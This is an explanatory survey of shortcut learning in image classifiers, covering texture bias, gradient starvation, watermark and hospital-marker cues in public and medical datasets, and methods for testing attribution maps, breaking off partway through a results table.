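*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment that swaps cues. The experiment used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a different class, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are inherently biased towards texture.

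Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They raise three objections to the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" also contains colours and pieces of contour from the second class, so a network that gives that class may not be using texture.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from all positions therefore receives much more evidence for the texture's class.
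- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have steered them towards shape.

Their more general objection is that a forced choice shows which cue wins a conflict, not how much a network needs each cue. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one kind of cue at a time and measured

relative accuracy = accuracy on the changed images / accuracy on the originals

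The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories. To weaken global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid weakened local shape, meaning the contours of parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written category names instead of icons.

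| Viewer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed but only 28% when the small pieces were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. Training matters more than the type of network in some of these comparisons. A modern training recipe raised the share ResNet-50 kept after shuffling from 28% to 62%, nearly level with a ViT, but EfficientNet stayed at 24%.

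The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because the changes differ in strength. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. A network could keep 80% of its accuracy by using the remaining texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, and the finer grid has ten seams, compared with four in the coarser one. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern training may help partly because some of its image alterations resemble the shuffling.

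The shuffled images provide stronger evidence. Shuffling leaves the texture measurements unchanged, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Texture alone was therefore not enough for it, unless the seams did most of the damage. (VGG-16 did much better on the texturised images described earlier, but those had no seams.)

In a 224-pixel image, the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The ResNet-50 did well on images shuffled into the larger pieces but not the smaller ones, so much of what it uses seems to fit within a third of the image's width but not within a sixth. That is larger than a single BagNet patch, but still local. The ResNet-50's poor results on the smaller pieces don't contradict BagNet's accuracy, because nearly every 33-pixel window in the finely shuffled images would cross a boundary between pieces.

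Both results can hold for the same network. Suppose a network recognises a cat by either its fur or the shape of its ears. Smoothing the fur hardly lowers its accuracy, because the ears remain. But if an experimenter gives the cat an elephant's skin, the network receives evidence for both classes, and it may classify the image as an elephant because the skin covers more of the picture. A claim about "bias" therefore has to specify whether it refers to Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues' finding that a conflicting texture can override shape, or to the smoothing experiment's finding that the network often still classifies correctly with less texture.

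Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks for medical images depended more on colour than those for everyday photographs, while those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas, for example, look much like repeating patterns from above. The cues a network relies on therefore depend on what predicts the label in its training data.

### Why an easy cue crowds out others

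A network can learn one predictive cue and neglect another that is just as reliable, partly because of the formula used to adjust its weights during training.

Take a problem with two classes. The margin *m* of a training image is the score of its correct class minus the score of the wrong one, so it is positive when the network is right. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Each image's effect on the weights is proportional to the steepness of this loss:

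1 / (1 + e^m)

The factor equals one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once the network classifies an image correctly and confidently, that image hardly changes the weights, even if it contains useful cues the network has not yet learned.

Suppose that every training image contains an easy cue of strength 3 and a hard cue of strength 1, and that both always indicate the correct class. A simple linear network gives them the weights w_easy and w_hard, so the margin is

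m = 3 · w_easy + 1 · w_hard

Both weights start at zero. In each update, a weight changes in proportion to the strength of its cue, so w_easy is always three times w_hard. The easy cue therefore supplies nine tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 4, the hard cue contributes only 0.4, and the updates are about 28 times smaller than at the start.

The model classifies every training image correctly, but if the easy cue points to the wrong class in a new image, the margin is −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2 and the predicted label is wrong. Without the easy cue in the training data, the hard cue would have had to supply the whole margin of 4. More training doesn't correct the imbalance, because the ratio of the weights stays the same.

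Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, because the cue that the network learns first uses up the gradient that would have taught it the others. Simplicity bias is the related tendency of networks to settle on the simplest cue that fits the training data, even when a more complex one is at least as reliable. Gradient starvation explains why the network may not go on to learn the other cues as well. The easy cue in the example is stronger than the others, but in a deep network a cue may be easy to learn because the early layers already respond to it.

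The result changes if the easy cue sometimes indicates the wrong class during training. An image with a margin of −3.2 has a factor of 0.96, which gives it about 53 times as much influence as an image with a margin of 4. A few images with misleading easy cues can therefore keep pushing the network to learn the hard cue.

Li and colleagues trained a network on a two-class version of MNIST with coloured digits. The network quickly learned colour, the easier cue, at the start of training and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. Noise probably obscures the fine strokes of a digit more than its overall colour.

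Reliance on colour fell when the network learned from smaller batches, the groups of images that it averages over for each update. Li and colleagues' theory also predicts that the network favours the digit when updates are computed from small random batches, but the shortcut when they are computed from the whole dataset. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network have already formed for the two cues, so it doesn't explain how those parts arise. It also uses a squared loss instead of the logistic one, but updates still shrink as the network's error does.

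### Changing how reliable a cue is during training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how often an easy cue was right. They blended a texture into each CIFAR-10 image, with one texture for each of the ten classes. In a fraction *p* of the training images, the texture matched the object's class, and in the rest it came from another class. At p = 0.10 the texture carries no information about the label, and at p = 1 it identifies the label perfectly. For *K* classes, the information in bits is

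I = log₂K + p · log₂p + (1 − p) · log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

With ten classes, this gives 0 bits at p = 0.10, about 1.7 at p = 0.75 and 3.3 at p = 1.

In the main experiment, Park and colleagues left the image encoders unchanged and trained only a probe, a simple classifier that reads an encoder's output. They used six pretrained encoders, including ResNets, a ViT and CLIP, and also the raw pixels. They then tested the probes on images in which the object and the texture indicated different classes. The table gives averages over the seven kinds of input:

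| Training images with a matching texture | Conflict images labelled by object | Conflict images labelled by texture | Accuracy with the texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

Accuracy on the conflict images fell from 56.9% to 11.4% as the texture became perfectly predictive. Most of the fall came between 75% and 100%, consistent with the calculation above. The probe has to use the object to correctly label training images whose texture doesn't match their label, and these images make up a quarter of the training set at 75% but none of it at 100%.

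In the last column, probes that had learned from a perfectly predictive texture labelled only 35.6% of images correctly when the texture was gone, even though another probe reached 66% using the encoders' output. This is direct evidence of crowding out, because it shows that the probes had learned less about the objects, beyond any preference for the texture when the two cues conflicted.

The pattern held when Park and colleagues made the texture fainter or stronger. Accuracy on conflict images fell from 70.4% to 28.2% with the faintest overlay and from 52.0% to 7.8% with the strongest. Degrading the training images didn't prevent reliance on the texture when it remained perfectly predictive, and accuracy on conflict images was only 5.6%.

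An ordinary test set may not reveal that a network relies on texture. In a simpler experiment with drawn shapes and textures, a small convolutional network with normal training labelled 89.4% of the images correctly when shape and texture agreed, but only 5.6% when they conflicted. A second network, first trained with random textures, scored almost the same when they agreed (87.7%) but still reached 81.2% when they conflicted.

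The probes can't show how a whole network acquires a shortcut, because a frozen encoder has already learned about objects elsewhere. Park and colleagues therefore also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 end to end on the CIFAR-10 images. When 75% of the textures matched, these networks labelled 74.7% of conflict images by texture, compared with 29.3% for the probes. One likely reason is that they had to learn to recognise objects from scratch, while the texture was available from the start.

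Early training with an uninformative texture only briefly kept these networks from relying on texture. At first they labelled 30.5% of conflict images by object and 6.8% by texture. After one further pass through training data in which the texture was highly predictive, they labelled 4.7% by object and 82.7% by texture. After 48 passes, every network labelled all of the conflict images by texture, regardless of its early training.

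The protection lasted better on an easier task, recognising handwritten digits drawn in different textures. After one pass of the later training, a small convolutional network still labelled 63.3% of conflict images correctly if only a quarter of its early textures had matched, and 12.5% if three quarters had. A small attention-based network reached 95.4% when a quarter had matched. The logistic factor may explain part of the difference between the tasks, because a network that already classifies the objects confidently has little error left for a new cue to remove. The CIFAR-10 networks still misclassified most images, so the texture could reduce their error much more.

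Park and colleagues' texture covers the whole image, so their results bear on shortcuts in general more than on single patches. A logo in one corner gives a weaker signal at the start of training. In a network that averages a 7 × 7 grid of features, a cue confined to one cell contributes only a forty-ninth of what it would if it filled every cell. Later layers can learn to amplify it, and CLIP's response to a word on a sticky note shows that a small cue can become very influential. But a network might learn to rely on a perfectly predictive logo more slowly than on an equally predictive texture, or might continue to use the object more. Repeating the experiment with the texture confined to one small square would test this.

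## Local cues found in public datasets and medical systems

Park and colleagues added the textures to CIFAR-10 themselves, so they knew which cue to test. In ordinary datasets, cues appear by accident, and researchers have to find one before they can test it, usually by looking at attribution maps. Sometimes they then change the cue and record the effect on the output, but in other cases the map is the only evidence.

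### The horse and the copyright watermark

Researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright watermark at the bottom, often in the left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, a relative of the bag-of-features models that inspired BagNet, which summarises small edge patterns in eight overlapping areas of the image and applies a linear formula to the summaries. The other was a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They detected horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

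The deep network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the watermark. When the researchers removed the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. It had not detected one in the same picture without the watermark, so the meadow can't be the reason.

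These edits therefore confirm the cue in both directions. Because they were made to individual photographs, they show that the watermark can decide the output, but not how often it does. The classifier in this famous example was also a Fisher vector classifier, not a deep network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that it was vulnerable because it keeps separate numbers for each area of the image, which makes a pattern in a fixed corner easy to learn. The deep network had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel".

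### Clustering the relevance maps

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them. The program computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and links each map to the *k* maps most similar to it:

w_ij = 1 if map *i* or map *j* is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise

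It then computes the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian of these links, L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In real data, a few stray links join the groups, so the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. The position of this jump suggests how many groups a person should look at.

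SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. The watermark probably forms two groups because its position in the shrunken map depends on the picture's format. SpRAy would have a harder time finding a cue that appeared in a different place in every photograph.

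The researchers already knew about the watermark from individual heatmaps. SpRAy's new discovery was that the deep network used a cue for the class "aeroplane" that came from image preparation, not from the photographs themselves. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which one group of heatmaps highlighted. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so intervention confirms this cue as well.

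### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, credit Anders et al. and Li, Evtimov et al. (2023, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*) with linking the watermark to the "carton" class. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), researchers used SpRAy to identify this cue in VGG-16. Carton photographs also often have a web address or a date in the lower right corner, but the usual preprocessing crops out that corner, so the network is unlikely to have learned this second cue.

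Li and colleagues noticed the watermark in heatmaps of a ResNet-50 and then tested it. The writing gives the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. They overlaid a transparent watermark with different wording, the Chinese for "shortcut" three times over, on every ImageNet validation image. The last two columns give the change in percentage points:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy without watermark | Change over all classes | Change on carton images |
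|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI's web images | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | LAION-2B web images | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

A shift toward "carton" explains only part of ResNet-50's large drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, while its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Text across the middle of an image also hides part of the object and may count as evidence for other classes.

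The rise on carton images is better evidence, because partly covering a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise. None of the cartons in the validation set has a watermark. When Li and colleagues added one, ResNet-50's accuracy on the class rose from 48% to 88%, or 20 more correct images out of 50. CLIP's gain of 12 points is only six more images, which is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues did find watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP, so those versions could have learned the cue.

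Training a ResNet-50 on restyled pictures, which discourage the use of texture, did not reduce its reliance on this cue. It gained 52 points on cartons, compared with 40 for the standard network. The paper's title refers to this problem, in which suppressing one shortcut strengthens another.

Bykov and colleagues looked for other classes that respond to such watermarks. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 ImageNet images, using Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or Arabic numerals, and recorded every class logit in 20 networks. They used AUROC to measure how well each logit separated watermarked images from unwatermarked ones. The Latin, Hindi and numeral strings mostly raised classes associated with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a stronger effect, and the classes they raised included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have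 no obvious connection with writing. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 logits were sensitive to Chinese characters.

The other scripts serve as a control because they cover about as much of the picture. This suggests that the differences between scripts come from something the networks learned from ImageNet. Intervention confirms this for the logits, but a change in a logit doesn't always change the predicted label.

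Classifiers built on these networks can inherit the cue. Bykov and colleagues kept a DenseNet-161 fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise the classes of another dataset, Caltech-256. Some of the new logits also responded to Chinese characters. Removing the 0.5% of the network's features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced this response, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

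### Catalogues of ImageNet's spurious features

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features, meaning features that are not part of the main object. They used a network trained to resist adversarial changes because its internal features are easier for people to recognise. For each class, they chose the five features in the network's final vector that best predicted the class, giving 5,000 class-feature pairs. Five crowd workers per pair used images and heatmaps to judge whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 630 pairs from 357 classes were spurious, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious.

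The catalogue by itself is inferred from heatmaps, since the workers judged what the heatmaps showed. It also counts reasonable evidence as spurious. For example, a flame is not part of a matchstick, but Singla and colleagues point out that it is a good sign of one. In a separate check with more images, the heatmaps kept highlighting the same thing for 86.8% of the spurious pairs, compared with 96.5% of the others.

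Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that catalogues of this kind leave it unclear whether the features do any harm. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the label when the object itself is absent. To find candidates, they split a class logit into contributions from separate components:

z_c(x) = constant + Σ_l α_l(x)

Each component *l*, found by principal component analysis, is a direction along which the network's features vary among the training images of class *c*. In the class "hummingbird", one component corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images. A researcher examined ten components for each class, taking about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the selections. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

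Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed only the feature. Four ImageNet networks labelled pictures of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird", even when bees, which have their own ImageNet class, were sitting on the feeder. These photographs contain no masks or pasted edges, so they avoid the artefacts described earlier. But the team used the component itself to find them, which favours pictures that trigger the network. They also compared different photographs instead of removing the feeder from one, so the result shows that a feeder can be sufficient for the "hummingbird" label, but not how much the label depends on the feeder when a hummingbird is present.

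A change inside the network provides further support. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the spurious components' positive contributions from the logit:

z_c(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious components

This made the networks less likely to give the label to pictures that showed only the spurious feature, with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy.

### Markers, drains and ink in medical images

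Routine care leaves cues in medical images. Radiographers place metal markers beside the patient to show left and right, and doctors draw on the skin around suspicious moles. A chest drain, a tube that removes air or fluid from around a lung, appears on an X-ray because a doctor has already begun treating the patient.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. According to Singla and colleagues, it had learned to identify hospital systems almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and it did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. If pneumonia is more common in one hospital than in another, recognising the hospital helps to guess the diagnosis. But a new hospital also has different machines and patients, so poor results there don't prove that the token was responsible. Changing the token on an otherwise identical X-ray would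 test that directly.

A network that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, show this for another attribute, the patient's sex. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. In one training set, nearly all patients with the condition were women and nearly all those without it were men. The other set was balanced. A simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the features of both networks about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.909. Yet when each network was judged on the group of patients it handled worst, the one trained on balanced data was much more accurate, which suggests that only the other network relied heavily on sex.

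The evidence on COVID-19 is somewhat closer to an intervention. Singla and colleagues cite a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues that found a network used text markers on chest X-rays to detect the disease. Li and colleagues report that COVID-19 models did significantly worse once cues such as hospital tags were gone.

Achara and colleagues list chest drains and surgical skin markings among the cues that have led medical networks to learn shortcuts. Bykov and colleagues also mention pen marks in skin cancer detection. Coloured patches, which appear in photographs of benign skin lesions, could instead make a malignant lesion look benign.

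Chest drains are particularly misleading in a test set. A network that detects them will correctly identify many patients with a collapsed lung, but these patients are already being treated. It may miss patients who have no drain yet and need the diagnosis most. Scoring the two groups separately would show a difference in accuracy but not its cause, because patients with drains may also have larger collapses that are easier to see. Digitally removing the drains from the images would show how much of the difference is due to them.

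### Models trained without class labels

Many medical projects have few labelled images, so their developers build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections for others to adapt. Some are trained without class labels. Kauffmann and colleagues, whose garbage-truck logo experiment opened this account, also studied a COVID-19 classifier built on such a network. The journal version of their work is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

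One study combined 2,597 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, before COVID-19 existed, with 535 from a newer collection on GitHub. The study converted the images into vectors with PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and trained a simple classifier on them to detect COVID-19. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It labelled every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%, and it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub patients who didn't have it.

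To find the reason, the researchers examined PubMedCLIP itself, which has no class logits to explain. Their method, BiLRP, starts from the similarity of two images' vectors and divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image:

similarity(x, x′) = Σ_ij R_ij

A large R_ij means that region *i* of the first image and region *j* of the second together make the vectors similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, the large values linked written annotations on the two X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that relying on this text made it hard to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within the GitHub collection.

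This conclusion is inferred from the maps and the pattern of errors. The GitHub images came from many sources and may have been harder to classify. Erasing the annotations and running the classifier again would show how many of the false alarms they caused. The researchers ran a similar test for the truck logo by pasting it into other pictures.

The same truck photographs gave different results in two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching differently cropped versions of a picture. In these networks, the similarity between photographs depended on the truck and not on the logo. But with fish, all three networks responded to the people in the pictures, much as BagNet responded to an angler's fingers. Kauffmann and colleagues kept only test images with people in them and rebalanced the classes, so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the kind of fish. Accuracy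 fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The drop supports the maps, but the test was not an intervention, since the remaining photographs may differ from the excluded ones in other ways besides containing people.

The researchers attribute such differences mainly to the training method. Text and faces help CLIP match pictures with their captions. A person in the middle of a photograph is likely to remain in the image after cropping, which makes people useful to SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

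In another of their cases, looking for patches is not enough because no single patch contains the cue. A program for inspecting factory products flagged an item as defective if its picture differed too much from pictures of good items. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects but also some of the background. Kauffmann and colleagues split the relevance into coarse and fine detail and traced the background part to very fine detail across the whole picture. When they resized the pictures with a better method that smooths away such detail, the share of defective items that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, which confirms that the program had relied on this detail.

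### From single heatmaps to tests on whole datasets

SpRAy groups heatmaps, but a person has to recognise the cue in each group. That doesn't work for a cue like a patient's sex in a brain scan, which networks can detect but doctors generally can't. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR for such cases. It compares three networks: the one under audit, a second trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as sex.

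For each network, OSCAR divides every test image's attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by their average score and takes each region's median rank over all the images. Let R_audit, R_balanced and R_attribute be the three resulting lists of ranks. The main measure is a partial correlation:

1. Predict R_audit from R_balanced with a straight-line fit and keep the errors, e_audit.
2. Do the same for R_attribute to get e_attribute.
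3. Compute ρ, the correlation between e_audit and e_attribute.

The lower face raises ρ if both the audited network and the gender network give it more weight than expected from the balanced network. The first two steps are necessary because the audited and attribute networks might agree only on regions that any network would use, such as the middle of the picture.

The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour in portraits, pleural effusion on X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They deliberately linked the label to gender or sex in the training data, but did not add the visual signs of sex to the images. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As they weakened the link, the correlation for X-rays moved towards zero and the one for portraits became negative.

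These correlations are evidence that two networks emphasise the same regions, not that the regions affect the diagnosis. The significance test also seems too lenient. It estimates how often chance would produce an equally strong correlation by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. But a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map is an enlarged grid of only 49 cells, so neighbouring regions have similar ranks. Shuffling removes this similarity between neighbours, which makes strong chance correlations look rarer than they are.

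Because OSCAR summarises the whole dataset in one map, it can miss a cue that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the correlation separately for each image and splits it into contributions from individual regions. It also reverses the comparison to obtain a "task" map, which shows where the audited network agrees with the balanced one beyond what the attribute network explains. A program then describes each image's two maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns.

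Of the ten images most typical of one portrait pattern, nine were misclassified, nine showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair. Blond men were rare in the training data. A fifth of the test images, chosen for inspection using the patterns, contained well over a fifth of the errors. An auditor could use the method to decide which images to inspect first, even without knowing what the cue is.

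Achara and colleagues masked an eighth of each image to test whether the regions affect the output. Masking the regions with the highest task scores usually lowered accuracy more than masking random ones. Masking the regions with the highest shortcut scores had weak and inconsistent effects. If the network relied on those regions for its shortcut, masking them should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. The gap narrowed for chest X-rays in some versions of the test, but it widened for Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water.

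In Waterbirds the background is the shortcut by design, so the masking test's failure is informative. Masking an eighth of the picture leaves most of the water visible, and the mask itself may disturb the network, so the test neither confirms nor rules out the regions on the map. Changing the training data gave a clearer result for a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, where the gap between the best and worst groups was 41 percentage points with skewed data and 12 with balanced data. The network had evidently learned something linked to sex, but this comparison doesn't show where it is in the image.

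### Why these cases give no rate

In the 357 ImageNet classes in Singla and colleagues' catalogue and the 233 in Neuhaus and colleagues', people recognised features of adversarially trained networks as something other than the object. The number of classes with shortcuts could be lower than these counts, because some of the features are reasonable evidence or rarely change a label. It could also be higher, because people examined only five or ten features per class and could not have recognised a cue such as fine detail spread across the picture.

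Individual cases are selected even more strongly. A watermark or a hospital's metal token is likely to be tested and published because it is easy to spot in a heatmap, explain and edit out. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of edits, however thorough, covers only some of them.

To estimate how often image classifiers rely on local cues, researchers would have to choose a sample of datasets and networks in advance, apply the same edits to all of them and publish the negative results too. The deep network that ignored the horse watermark would be one such negative result. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported it only because they were comparing it with a classifier that relied on the watermark.

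## Tests of attribution maps against a known answer

For several of the shortcuts reported in public datasets, the only evidence is an attribution map, so it matters how often such maps are right. Checking a map is difficult because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network. Researchers instead scramble the network's weights and check that the map changes, remove the patches that the map ranks highest, or train a network to depend on a cue they have planted.

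### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) argues that a map useful for debugging must at least change when the network's weights do, because the weights hold what the network has learned. For example, the gradient map of the function f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 is (w_1, w_2). If training sets the weights to 2 and 1, the map is (2, 1), and if random weights of −0.3 and 0.8 replace them, the map becomes (−0.3, 0.8). An edge detector's output depends only on the photograph, so it would stay the same when the weights changed. It can still look like a good explanation because edges trace the object.

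In the full test, a researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares each new map with the original. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In a companion test, the researcher trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map, discarding negative values at each layer on the way back to the image. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), names it as a method whose maps turned out not to depend on the weights or the training data.

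Passing the weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a program that drew random noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its network's maps changed greatly after the weights were randomised, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the network sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on the images used. If a photograph shows a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that trace it, because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, since it highlighted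 the right object for each network and produced different maps for a random network. The plain gradient also passed.

### Removing the patches that the map ranks highest

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised two tests called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the highest score in the map to the lowest and tracks the probability of the original class. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early.

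Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, use a version called the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS). Let M_i be 1 if the network still gives its original label after *i* steps of removing the highest-ranked patches first, and 0 if it doesn't. L_i is the same for removing the lowest-ranked patches first. With *n* steps,

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · [(n − i + 1)/n]³

The cubed factor gives the early steps most of the weight. With four patches, removed one at a time, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. Suppose that a garbage-truck photograph has four patches and that the network loses the label once no useful cue remains:

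| What the network uses | Order of patches in the map | DDS |
|---|---|---|
| Only the logo | Logo, road, sky, wall | 1.55 |
| Only the logo | Road, logo, sky, wall | 0.42 |
| Either the logo or the hopper | Logo, hopper, sky, road | 0.55 |

The last map ranks the patches as well as possible, but it scores barely higher than the middle map, which ranks an irrelevant patch first. Removing the logo alone doesn't change the either-or network's label, so its map scores zero at the first and most heavily weighted step. Such scores can be used to rank maps of one network, but comparing them between networks is unreliable.

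The fill used for deleted patches also affects the results. Blacked-out patches disturbed Jain and colleagues' ResNet so much that LIME's ranking did hardly better than a random one. Deletion tests also give an advantage to methods that work by removing patches. Dembinsky and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 often had a high DDS before any special training, especially with methods such as occlusion and LIME.

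Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the network on images with pixels already deleted. A researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the fill, trains a new network on the altered images, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are replaced. Because the new network has seen the fill in training, any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information.

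But retraining tests what information the images contain, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose the original network relies only on the logo and the map correctly shows this. After the researcher deletes the logo everywhere, the new network can learn to use the hopper instead and be just as accurate, so a faithful map gets a poor score. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the label, as it did in the searches for minimal sets of pixels.

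### Planting a cue

A test with a planted cue comes closer to having a known answer. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis on X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image. They ask whether an explanation method would reveal the problem.

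They built such networks for three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of the hand, detecting arthritis of the knee, and naming dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they added a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They then measured each network's reliance on the cue by adding it to new images:

spurious score = P( label is class *j* with the cue added | label was not *j* without it )

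Here *j* is the class that had the cue in training. A network counted as "spurious" if this score was above 0.85, and as "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Intervention therefore establishes which networks are spurious, independently of any attribution map.

The researchers tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. For images with the tag, they used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. That ideal map is correct for a spurious network and wrong for a normal one:

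| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dog breeds, spurious network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
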